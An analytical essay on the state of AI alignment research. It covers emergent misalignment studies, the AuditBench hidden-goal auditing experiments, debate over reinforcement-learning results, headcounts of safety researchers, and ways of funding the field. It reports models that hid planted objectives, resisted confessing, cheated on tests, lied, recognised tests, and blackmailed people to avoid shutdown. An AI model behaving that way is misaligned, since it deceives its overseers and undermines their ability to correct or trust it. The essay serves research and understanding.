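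Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that it wasn't specific to code. They generated questions in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote three kinds of answer to them: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

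Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Of its 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 or so whose activity had risen most after the bad training, and strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misbehaviour. This narrowed the list to ten. The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change. They also found that training on only 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment from a model that had been trained on insecure code.

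A later replication found limits to the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, repeating each run with a different random seed. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. By saving copies of the models during training, they found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before their wider behaviour got worse. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They conclude that emergent misalignment mostly results from training for too long.

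That conclusion seems too strong. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this without losing more than 10% of task performance. They suggest that this is partly because the test also includes questions about harm and safety, so it overlaps with the training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried other training schedules and found no strong run that learned the task equally well while staying better aligned. Stopping early may work simply because the model learns slightly less of everything.

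Researchers still disagree about why the effect happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: training strengthens a bad persona already in the model, the model infers a bad intention from the data, or something about the training process favours broad changes over narrow ones. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* criticises the work on internal features for treating language models too much like people, and proposes predicting the spread from how similar the data look to the original model instead.

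The measurements are also less reliable than they look. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that scoring the same answers with a different AI judge or threshold can change such rates substantially. Rates from different papers therefore shouldn't be compared. The usual test also doesn't distinguish a malicious model from one that has become worse at answering.

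This shows that training can change a model's character in ways its developers didn't intend or expect, and nothing suggests that only weak models have this problem. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, it was worse in larger models (the correlation with size was 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice). A group that could afford only small models might never have discovered it, and other effects may appear only in models larger than today's.

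The correlation for code comes mostly from a few models with more than 200 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about superintelligence. Anyone who asked these models also got answers expressing a desire to hurt people. A more capable model might not reveal such a desire, and even an easy repair helps only if someone knows the model needs it.

### Hunting for a planted goal

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game to test whether people could detect a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to have one, then asked four teams who didn't know what it was to find it.

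The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the network that scores answers during training, even where those scores were mistaken. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods, explains how researchers gave the model this objective. They first trained it on invented documents describing an AI that behaves this way, then trained it to show some of the behaviours in the documents. It picked up the others without direct training.

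Marks and colleagues reported that three of the four teams found the objective. This was encouraging, but the result came from one model and only four teams. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a much larger test with AI auditors.

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. They planted each behaviour using either documents describing it or example conversations showing it. Many of the models confessed when asked, which a competent schemer would not do, so the researchers also trained them against confessing, again in two ways. That made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.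 It did this 16 times per model with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that get the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many suggested openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

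In the three most successful methods, a second AI model wrote the large and varied set of prompts. Without that help, the same methods worked no better than ordinary chat. Most tools that read or changed the model's internals helped less than the researchers might have hoped, and trying to make models more honest made the auditor perform worse. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent with a tool that revealed useful evidence could still fail, because it used the tool too little, couldn't tell the evidence from noise or drew the wrong conclusion.

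Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best method found over 80% of behaviours planted with documents. When the researchers had used example conversations instead, the best tools were only modestly better than chat, and most of that advantage disappeared in models given the tougher of the two kinds of training against confessing.

The main advantage of this kind of experiment is that the researchers know the answer, because they planted it. Even someone with no talent for auditing can tell which auditor succeeded by comparing the findings with what was planted. Auditing methods can therefore be given a score that people can try to improve.

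The agent in *AuditBench* knew that there was one hidden behaviour to find, but a company auditing its newest model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. If it finds nothing, it can't tell whether the model is fine or the audit wasn't good enough. A goal that emerged over months of ordinary training might also be harder to find than one that researchers added afterwards, and a superintelligent model might recognise the audit and adjust its answers. The experiment can usefully show that a method fails on an easier problem, but success doesn't show that the method will work on the harder one.

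### Are researchers choosing the easy problems?

Critics of the whole experimental approach say that alignment researchers might choose problems because they can make progress on them, and not because solving them would make a superintelligence safe. The researchers would then be like the drunk in an old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there, although he dropped them somewhere else.

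A commenter on *PSA* explained why this might happen even to sensible people. People trying to align current systems will look for the easiest methods that work, and many of those work only because the models are weak. For example, a company can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning if the model needs to write out its plans and makes little effort to hide them. Such work can produce years of real successes, including papers, prizes and safer products, without progress on the main problem. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* similarly complained in 2023 that many people were working on techniques that would predictably fail for superhuman systems.

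One reply is that researchers can deliberately create the hard problems in order to study them, as they do with model organisms such as the models in the auditing game. Hubinger wants to use model organisms next on a danger that he thinks companies have barely encountered, the effect of training AI agents to pursue goals over long periods. If the method works, researchers could study the problem before it appears in a product. Yudkowsky's objection still applies, though, because researchers can recreate only the problems they have foreseen.

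A lot of experimental work also isn't meant to produce deep insights. If a company spends two years getting AI systems to find flaws in each other's answers, an outsider may learn almost nothing from the resulting papers. The company still gets better at catching errors, and has tools and experienced staff it can use on the next model. Outsiders who judge such work by whether it changes their view of the problem will underrate it.

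A commenter on *PSA* considers ARC's theoretical work some of the most promising in the field but said that dismissing incremental progress is a huge mistake. Many people now hope to align systems that are slightly better than humans and then improve the methods along the way, so a method may not need to work at every level of capability. The commenter also said they might recommend developing model organisms if someone asked for the best way to work on alignment.

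Theorists can make the same mistake. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* also criticised theoretical work for being disconnected from real models. Mathematicians like problems they can prove things about, and the reviewers of MIRI's papers couldn't tell whether its theorems would help align an AI.

The criticism is a good reason to examine individual projects, but it doesn't justify rejecting experiments altogether. A useful question for each project is what would happen if the models could understand and resist the method. An experiment that includes some resistance, as *AuditBench* does by training models not to confess, provides more evidence about a stronger system than one that relies on the model's cooperation.

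### How reassuring are the results so far?

Two senior Anthropic researchers have reached different levels of confidence from much the same evidence. Jan Leike, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, is the more optimistic of the two in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), despite its title. He has been hopeful for years, and said in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours that the field had an approach it could "actually iterate on".

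Leike admits that 2025 began badly. Companies were rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and training rewards what works. Some of the resulting models cheated on programming tests, lied often, or would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. He was worried enough to write an internal memo, which he says has not held up well.

He changed his mind because of a measure called automated auditing, in which one AI agent tries to get the model to misbehave in an invented scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and another AI judges the conversation. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Simple changes to training were often enough to produce improvements. After Anthropic added some examples and training scenarios about blackmail and similar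 behaviour, the rate of such behaviour in its tests fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

One worry is that the models only seemed to improve because they got better at recognising tests. Leike says his team looked at the internals of Claude Opus 4.5, found training data that made it more aware of being tested, and removed that data. The model then recognised tests less often and behaved better, though it would be expected to behave worse if its good behaviour had been an act. He concludes that this awareness has some effect, but a small one compared with the overall improvement. He can't vouch for other companies' models.

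Hubinger also thinks current models are pretty well aligned, but he argues that the problems that made people expect alignment to be hard haven't come up yet. One of these is supervising a system smarter than the supervisor. People can still read what a model did and tell whether it was bad, so researchers have a reliable answer to learn from. Leike agrees and says researchers are still working "on easy mode".

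Another problem is making sure that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they will also behave well where nobody can check. Hubinger says that developers have met this one, but only in an easy form. In early 2024 he described three ways that it could become catastrophic and gave each a probability:

- **Learning to predict text** might produce a misaligned model by itself. He gave this 5–10%, and has since lowered it to 1–5%.
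- **Reinforcement learning might bring out a bad persona** that the model had learned from human writing (10–15%).
- **Long-term tasks**, such as running a business, might reward an agent for seeking money and power, until it becomes a consistent planner with its own goals and hides them (20–25%).

Emergent misalignment and blackmail belong to the second group. Hubinger thinks these personas have been easy to catch because they resemble evil AIs from fiction, which act badly in obvious ways. A weak model can't imitate a real superintelligence well enough for training to reward it, but a strong one might, and a misaligned persona of that kind could be much better at hiding. He still considers the third danger the most serious, and thinks companies haven't done enough long-term training to find out whether it is real.

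So they disagree mainly about what the reinforcement learning of 2025 tested. Leike had feared that more of it would produce deceptive agents with goals of their own, and he counts Anthropic's success in managing the problems as evidence against that fear. Hubinger thinks that most of this training still just brings out personas that were already in the model, so the success is weak evidence about what much longer training will do. Hubinger has the better argument on this narrow point, because Leike says that companies are still increasing the amount of reinforcement learning, and the 2025 results can't rule out a danger that appears only after much longer training.

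Leike's evidence still has some value. If alignment were as hard as the most pessimistic people thought, it would be surprising for a few examples and training scenarios to stop models from blackmailing in the tests. But his main measure relies on AI auditors, and the auditor in *AuditBench* missed a large share of the behaviours it was looking for. That auditor was a fairly small model examining models trained not to confess, so we can't infer from this result how much Anthropic's own auditors miss. It does show that a clean audit is weak evidence when a model has learned to hide something.

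Results reported since Leike's essay have also been mixed. They include Claude Opus 4.7's cheating on impossible programming tasks and the attempted hack of Hugging Face. People were able to find and study both failures, which fits Hubinger's description of the easy version of the problem. But developers haven't fully solved even that version.

Others have also become less worried, though they don't agree on how much danger remains. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no more progress. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that lots of things start to break down once models are far beyond humans. Such estimates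 are experts' reactions to the evidence rather than measurements, and people who saw the same experiments could reasonably give very different ones.

### Doing both

Many researchers want both theory and experiment. The commenter on *PSA* who defended incremental work also wanted more investment in foundations, because they saw a real chance that current methods will stop working as AI rapidly improves itself. Resolution plans to combine theory and experiment in one programme.

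People who seem to disagree about whether experiments should come first are sometimes answering different questions: how the field should divide its effort overall, and where the next researcher would be most useful. If experiments already get most of the money and people, someone can believe experiments deserve the largest share and still advise a talented mathematician to work on theory. Christiano, who runs ARC, is one example.

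Theory and experiment also depend on each other in practice. Experiments on weak models are much more useful if researchers can predict how the results will change in stronger ones, and a theory that makes such predictions needs experiments to test it. Hubinger asks for a science of generalisation that would let researchers predict what a model will learn from a given kind of training. There are small signs that this is possible. Zhang and colleagues could predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after the narrow training by looking at its internal activity beforehand. This works only for one kind of training on present models, so it is a long way from Fermi's *k*, but other researchers can check the prediction.

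## Is direct technical work on alignment shrinking?

Where one more researcher would help most depends partly on how many people already do each kind of work. Some people think the kind they care about is in decline. The commenter on *PSA* who saw a slump was referring to theoretical work. Another described a "silent shift" towards what they called meta-alignment, research that might turn out to be useful for alignment but isn't part of any concrete plan for solving it. A third complained that AI companies share much less than they used to. Nguyen and Barnett say only that few people work directly on aligning superintelligence, which could be true even if the number is growing.

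None of these people claimed that experimental work is shrinking. The fear that direct technical work is in decline could mean that fewer people do it or that they publish less, both of which were almost certainly false up to 2025. It could also mean that technical workers make up a smaller share of the field, which is doubtful, or that less of their work deals with superintelligence, which may have been true for a few years.

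### Counting people

In the most detailed headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. He estimated that another 500 did non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, up from 100. The technical figure includes people who work outside alignment, such as those who forecast AI progress or protect AI products from attackers.

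McAleese listed every organisation he could find, looked at its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of people. The largest technical entry is the UK AI Security Institute, with 50. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, together only 14% of the total.

Several readers thought the company figures were too low, and one believed that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese had tried to count teams that work full time on safety or interpretability. He accepted that a company could also have many people who work on safety some of the time, and that they would add up. University researchers are also easy to miss, since many do relevant work without calling it AI safety or joining a safety organisation. Only one Chinese research group appears on the technical list.

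Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising. In 2022 he thought that fewer than 50 people had done technical work in 2016, but his 2025 estimate for that year was above 100. If he finds more long-established groups every time he looks, there are probably others he has missed, and the reader suggested that the true total might be 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change of method. He used to assume that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily, but he now counts every organisation as having its 2025 staff from the day it opened. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded.

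Some of the doubling from 300 to 600 also comes from better counting, because it compares a shorter list made in 2022 with a longer one made in 2025. The organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 have 386 technical workers between them, including three groups that have since closed or given up technical work. The 2025 list's exact total is 604, which is 56% higher. But this calculation assumes that those organisations were as large in 2022 as in 2025. Most were probably smaller, so the real growth was probably faster.

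Either way, the number of technical workers went up, and that would change only if large numbers of the people McAleese missed had left. His figures stop in September 2025.

### The technical share

The technical share of the field appears to have dropped from 75% in 2022 (300 of 400 workers) to about 55% in 2025 (600 of 1,100). The number of technical workers doubled, but the number of non-technical workers grew fivefold.

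Much of this drop may not be real. On McAleese's 2025 list, four non-technical organisations that all existed by 2019 have 100 workers between them: the Centre for the Governance of AI (40), the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (20) and the Ada Lovelace Institute (15). He had estimated the same number for the whole non-technical field in 2022. These organisations have probably grown since then, but it's hard to believe that the 2022 estimate was complete.

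Using the 2025 lists for both years gives a very different result:

| | Technical | Non-technical | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as estimated at the time | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| 2022, from the 2025 lists | 386 | 294 | 57% |
| 2025 | 604 | 489 | 55% |

The middle row again assumes that organisations had their 2025 staff in 2022. If policy groups have grown faster than technical ones since then, the technical share did fall, though probably by much less than 20 percentage points. The figures for organisations founded after 2022 don't depend on this assumption. Those organisations have 438 workers, of whom 243, or 55%, do technical work, which is about the same share as in the field as a whole.

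The non-technical figures may also be too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. If other broad policy institutes are similar, technical workers make up more than 55% of the people working on those risks.

Safety researchers may also be shrinking as a share of all AI researchers, even though their number is growing. In McAleese's model, technical safety grows by 21% a year, while a commenter roughly estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30–40%. At 35%, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher would fall by more than a quarter in three years.

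### Counting papers

Most AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, a public site. A search there for phrases specific to AI safety, counting each paper once, finds 427 papers from 2022, 890 from 2023, 2,191 from 2024 and 3,813 from 2025. The yearly total grew nearly ninefold in three years.

Such searches have problems. AI research as a whole has grown, and "alignment" and "safety" have become fashionable words, so some authors now use them for work they would once have described differently. A successful method can also stop being a safety topic. Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback and related techniques went from 43 in 2022 to 1,777 in 2025, mostly because these techniques became the normal way to finish training a chatbot. Counting all of these papers as alignment research would make the field appear to have grown enormously, but excluding them would leave out its most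 widely used result.

The number of papers has also grown much faster than the number of people. In 2022 the search found about 1.4 papers for each technical worker in McAleese's estimate, compared with 6.3 in 2025. Many of the papers probably come from people who don't appear in his headcount, since researchers are unlikely to have become more than four times as productive in three years. This is another reason to think his headcount is too low.

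Paper counts are a poor measure of theoretical work. MIRI worked on agent foundations for years, but the topic barely appears on arXiv before 2024, because its researchers often wrote forum posts and used different terms. Counts work better for interpretability, which is mostly experimental. A search finds 81 interpretability papers from 2022 and 657 from 2025, about the same growth rate as safety research in general.

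Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field's work by type. Arb went through every alignment paper on arXiv and every post on the Alignment Forum, where much of the theoretical discussion takes place, and linked to about 800 items. The review includes 34 papers that test models' general capabilities, 13 on how well models act on their own, 11 on whether they understand their own situation and 6 on biological or chemical weapons. These counts are much smaller than 3,813 because the review is a selection.

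Arb Research acknowledges that its reviewers aren't specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry. One group complained that its entry had working links with made-up titles. The review also mostly covers problems that people can already write papers about, so it tends to miss early and confused work, which is where a new theory would probably start. The review is useful for finding out what people are working on, but one year's edition can't show whether any of that work is growing.

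### What companies keep to themselves

Published work leaves out an unknown amount of company research. Arb Research used only public information and says this makes its account "off by some additional unknown factor". Its entry for OpenAI lists several safety teams but no public plan for alignment. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has written about his own views, which are not company policy.

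As an example of what outsiders miss, a commenter on *PSA* said that people who train commercial models to be more honest learn a lot about how to supervise a capable system but don't publish it. The commenter who complained about secrecy thought it also reduced outside groups' influence.

Companies publish some of their research outside of papers. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a "system card", a document that describes how it tested the model. Sodium, a LessWrong user, counted the pages in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, and found that the alignment section was by far the longest, at 65 pages, or 44% of the document. A search for papers would miss all of this work, and a review might list it as one item.

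Only the companies know how much of their safety research they leave unpublished. If they publish a smaller share of it than before, paper counts underestimate how much the total amount of research has grown. The total could have fallen only if companies had secretly been doing a huge amount of safety research in 2022 and then stopped, and nothing suggests that they did.

Secrecy is still a serious problem for anyone judging the research. A reader who can't follow a proof can ask someone else to check it, but nobody outside a company can check a result it keeps private. Researchers elsewhere may also waste months repeating an experiment that has already failed. MIRI's private research programme left outsiders in the same position, but the companies' unpublished work concerns models that millions of people use.

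### A few dozen people or a few hundred?

*PSA* appeared on 12 June 2026. Nguyen and Barnett wrote it quickly after talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community was working directly on how to align superintelligence. They said they were not accusing anyone of a mistake, and pointed out that they don't work on alignment themselves. Their list of people who do was short:

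- the Alignment Research Center;
- "probably" Resolution, which had launched the day before;
- parts of Google DeepMind, for some work on agent foundations and debate;
- scattered people at universities or working independently, some of them around Berkeley.

The list ended with two question marks and had no total, but McAleese's figures allow a rough guess at how many people it covers. He counts 4 people at the Alignment Research Center, 8 at Timaeus (which co-founded Resolution) and 8 across three small agent foundations groups. Adding part of Google DeepMind, the people who came to Resolution from the UK institute and a number of independent researchers might bring the total to a few dozen.

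In a reply, the commenter who defended incremental work said "probably a few hundred" people do "direct alignment work", counting research on existing models. This was also a guess, but it fits easily within McAleese's 600 technical workers.

The figures differ by a factor of about ten, but the writers mostly agree about what people are working on. The reply says that incremental improvements have received far more investment than methods meant to work at any level of capability. It adds that methods for detecting misalignment have grown much more than methods for building aligned systems, partly because people expect alignment to be easier once they have good examples of misalignment. Nguyen and Barnett could accept all of that. The disagreement is over whether incremental work counts as direct, and the reply says that excluding it stretches the definition.

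Several readers named groups that the post had left out, including CORAL, Geodesic Research, Softmax and Owain Evans's group, Truthful AI. By McAleese's figures, these four have only 12 people in total. The big omission is the companies, where many researchers try to align the next generation of models so that those models can help align later ones, and hope that this will eventually work for superintelligence. Nguyen and Barnett call this indirect. Someone who expects the plan to succeed would probably say that these researchers are doing the most important alignment work.

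The narrow definition is also hard to apply consistently. One commenter asked why Google DeepMind's work on debate should count when other work on training models does not. Debate is a way of deciding which answers to reward, and the commenter said it clearly won't work at every level of capability and would need other methods as well. If debate counts because it might help with the first superintelligent systems, some of the work on honesty probably should too.

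A very broad definition gives larger numbers. Arb Research guessed that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people worked "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training on its outputs. Most of them are on the teams that turn a raw model into a product. Two years earlier, the guess for much the same category was about 1,000. These figures don't show that the work has halved, because "more than 500" sets no upper limit and such guesses are very loose. For example, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives a range of 2 to 20 people for weak-to-strong generalisation, where researchers use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one.

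### Work on superintelligence since 2022

Neither Nguyen and Barnett nor the long reply gives a figure for an earlier year, so they can't show whether work on superintelligence is growing or shrinking. There is some evidence of a fall between 2022 and 2025. Among the groups that McAleese classes as theory or agent foundations, those that existed in 2022 have 21 people, 10 of them at MIRI. The total for 2025 is 12, after removing MIRI, which gave up most of its technical research in 2024, and adding a new one-person group. These groups' share of all technical workers fell from about 5% to 2%, partly because the number of technical workers rose. The numbers are small, depend heavily on MIRI, and leave out theorists in larger groups such as the UK institute.

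OpenAI also gave up its most explicit alignment effort. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to align systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. The team broke up in May 2024 after its two leaders left. Arb Research found no named successor, though OpenAI still has an alignment team.

The complaint is older than these losses. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* said in 2023 that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world and that barely anyone was working on the core difficulties of aligning superhuman systems. If that was right, direct work on those difficulties was never a large effort.

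The picture is less gloomy if we look at which problems researchers say they want to solve. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* matches research programmes to a list of classic worries about superintelligence. It finds 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 that address corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. But the review counts any programme whose results might help, regardless of its size, and some study only present models. Nguyen and Barnett would probably call many of these programmes indirect.

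Even on the narrow definition, the number of people doing direct work has probably started to rise again. Resolution has a large grant to spend, and Christiano is back at ARC. But some of Resolution's founders were already working on the same questions, so how much it adds will depend on whether it can hire people who would otherwise have done something else.

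## Paying other people to solve the problem

If too few people are working on how to align superintelligence, an obvious remedy is to pay more people to do it. Money is less scarce than it used to be. Coefficient Giving could grant Resolution $160 million within months of its launch, and the funding platform Manifund has held an essay prize on how to manage a "coming torrent of funding". *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* presents the results. Whether money can buy a solution depends heavily on whether the people spending it would recognise one.

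### The client and the seven red lines

In a comedy sketch called "The Expert", a client asks an engineer to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The engineer explains that he can't, because at most two lines on a flat sheet of paper can be mutually perpendicular. He adds that seven would need seven dimensions, and the client concludes that the drawing is possible in principle.

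John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks this usually happens when people pay for thinking they could not have done themselves. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) is about AI researchers, but most of its argument applies to human ones. An ignorant client may ask for something incoherent. The expert may then guess wrongly what the client needs, or both may mistakenly believe they understand each other. Wentworth considers the sketch too optimistic because the client in it already has a real expert. Someone that ignorant would be at least as likely to hire a person who knows no more than they do, or one who knows better and hides the problems. And a client who can't see that the work has failed won't look for anyone better, so trial and error doesn't help.

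Wentworth had made a similar argument in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), using Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. The king could have paid almost any price for protection. That same year, an English farmer named Benjamin Jesty protected his wife and sons by infecting them with cowpox. Even if the king had heard of Jesty, he would have had no way to distinguish him from all the other people with a remedy. The essay's modern example is Jeff Bezos, who could perhaps cure cancer in five years by spending a billion dollars in the right way, if he knew what that was.

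The smallpox example has evidence for both sides. In 1721 British doctors tested inoculation, which used smallpox itself and was older and riskier than vaccination, on six condemned prisoners, who went free in return. All six survived, and one of them then nursed smallpox patients without falling ill. The next year the Prince and Princess of Wales had two of their daughters inoculated. The couple could learn something from the prisoners without understanding medicine or knowing in advance which doctor was right.

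### When checking is easier than doing

Critics of Wentworth's 2023 essay made the same point more generally. People can pay others for skilled work, as they do in most office jobs, because it is often easier to be confident that a job was done correctly than to do it. Tim Cook could tell whether an iPhone made calls without being able to design one, and anyone with a television could see that Apollo 11 had reached the Moon.

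A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay gave what seems to me the best version of this reply.

If checking a solution were no easier than finding one, someone who had really solved alignment could persuade others no better than someone with a wrong answer could. Science would hardly work in such a world. The reviewer still thought that delegation needed a cautious buyer who moves one step at a time and thinks for a long time about each proposal.

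Wentworth replied to his critics that paying for thinking succeeds mostly when the buyer could have done the work, when the product is standardised, or when the buyer only has to satisfy other people who can't judge it either. Medicine is partly standardised. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, but other doctors have some idea of what ought to work. Wentworth also described his uncle, who runs a septic tank business and hired someone to write an app to track customers. The app was slow and full of bugs. One critic pointed out that the uncle could see this. But he couldn't tell which developer would do better, and he couldn't afford to keep buying apps until he found a better developer.

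Wentworth probably goes too far when he guesses that Boeing's planes are "wildly suboptimal" because nobody at the top could do each part of the design. Even if they are, passengers can see that the planes nearly always arrive, though not whether they have a rare flaw. Most people learned of the flaw in the 737 MAX's flight-control software only after two crashes had killed 346 people. Aviation authorities could then ground the planes while Boeing fixed the software.

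People can even check an ability they lack. Suppose a colour-blind woman has a red ball and a green ball that look the same to her, and a friend claims to see a difference. She puts the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the friend whether she did. A friend who was bluffing would be right half the time, so the chance of ten correct answers in a row would be 1 in 1,024. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. It works because she knows the right answer each time, though it doesn't teach her how the balls differ. Researchers also know the right answer when they plant a hidden goal in a model and ask auditors to find it.

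So a buyer doesn't need expertise if success is visible, the test is safe to run and the buyer has asked for the right thing. Parts of alignment research meet these conditions. A funder can pay one mathematician to check another's proof, or ask for a tool that finds planted goals more often than existing tools do. Nobody has such a test for whether a method will keep a superintelligence safe, which is the assurance the funder most wants to buy. Wentworth recommends that clients learn as much of the subject as they can, and he expects even partial understanding to help. Learning a few more ways that methods can fail will help a funder turn down some bad proposals.

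### One sound proposal in a hundred

A reviewer who is right nine times in ten can still accept mostly unsound proposals if few proposals are sound. Suppose that 1 proposal in 100 is sound, and that the reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the reviewer accepts 9 of the 10 sound ones and 99 of the 990 unsound ones. Only 9 of the 108 accepted proposals, or about 8%, are sound.

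| | Sound, accepted | Unsound, accepted | Share of accepted that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 proposals | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Twice as many proposals | 18 | 198 | 8% |
| Reviewer accepts every sound proposal | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| Twice the share of sound proposals | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Reviewer accepts 1% of unsound proposals | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |

Spending more to attract more proposals of the same quality doesn't change the share. Attracting better applicants helps, but making the reviewer harder to fool helps much more.

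The funder in the second row gets 18 sound proposals instead of 9. The nine extra are useful if the projects can run side by side and the bad ones only waste money, as in most research funding, but much less useful if someone eventually has to choose one method and rely on it.

A second reviewer with the same error rates would also help. If both have to approve, about 8 sound proposals and 10 unsound ones get through, and the share of approved proposals that are sound rises to 45%. But this assumes the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. Reviewers who learned the subject from the same people will often be misled by the same argument, and applicants can learn what those reviewers like.

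### Prizes

With a prize, the buyer doesn't have to choose a researcher in advance, but does need a way to recognise the winner. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea to within half a degree. Many astronomers expected an astronomical solution, but John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, solved the problem with a watch. He spent decades on the work and years arguing with the judges over his money, but the judges could test whether the watch was accurate enough by sending it on a voyage to a port of known longitude.

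The AI Alignment Prize, an early alignment contest, accepted work on the subject in general. Its organisers, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, reported in *Announcement* that the first round, at the end of 2017, drew over 40 entries. They were pleased enough to raise the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000, shared among six winners. The next three rounds drew 37, 12 and 10 entries. The organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the time it took them to run the contest. One entrant suspected that newcomers had looked at the winning entries and decided they couldn't compete.

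In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried a narrower contest, on the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows about the diamond in the vault. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had already described, even if it didn't solve the problem. A proposal that ARC hadn't considered could earn $50,000 if it looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. When several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could publish a counterexample, which later entries also had to survive. ARC offered to comment on rough outlines, and admitted that the rules weren't fully precise and that the awards were at its discretion. Still, an entrant who lost to a known counterexample could read it and see why the proposal failed, without having to trust ARC's judgment.

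The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers the first batch of 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. ARC eventually received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. The quality of the entries surprised the organisers, and a few contained tricks or counterexamples they hadn't seen, but most explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

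This result is encouraging mainly because it showed that outsiders with a clear statement of the problem could get roughly as far in a few weeks as the full-time researchers had. They then mostly got stuck in the same places. One person, whose proposals would have won $15,000 had they been eligible, estimated spending 20 to 30 hours on the work and didn't think it was substantive progress on alignment. They had wanted to understand the problem, though, and ARC gave this as a major purpose of the contest. The $274,000 was a cheap way to find and train potential researchers.

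Open Philanthropy ran a contest in 2023 for arguments that might change its views about AI, and received 135 submissions. It offered first prizes of $50,000, but gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament held the year before. It considered the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its views. The organisers had not run the tournament to win a prize, and Open Philanthropy could look at the finished work before paying.

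### Grants

Most researchers can't work for years in the hope of a prize, so funders usually pay in advance, judging the plan and the people. The largest recent attempt to bring in outsiders this way is the UK's Alignment Project. It asked for work on either of two questions from the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

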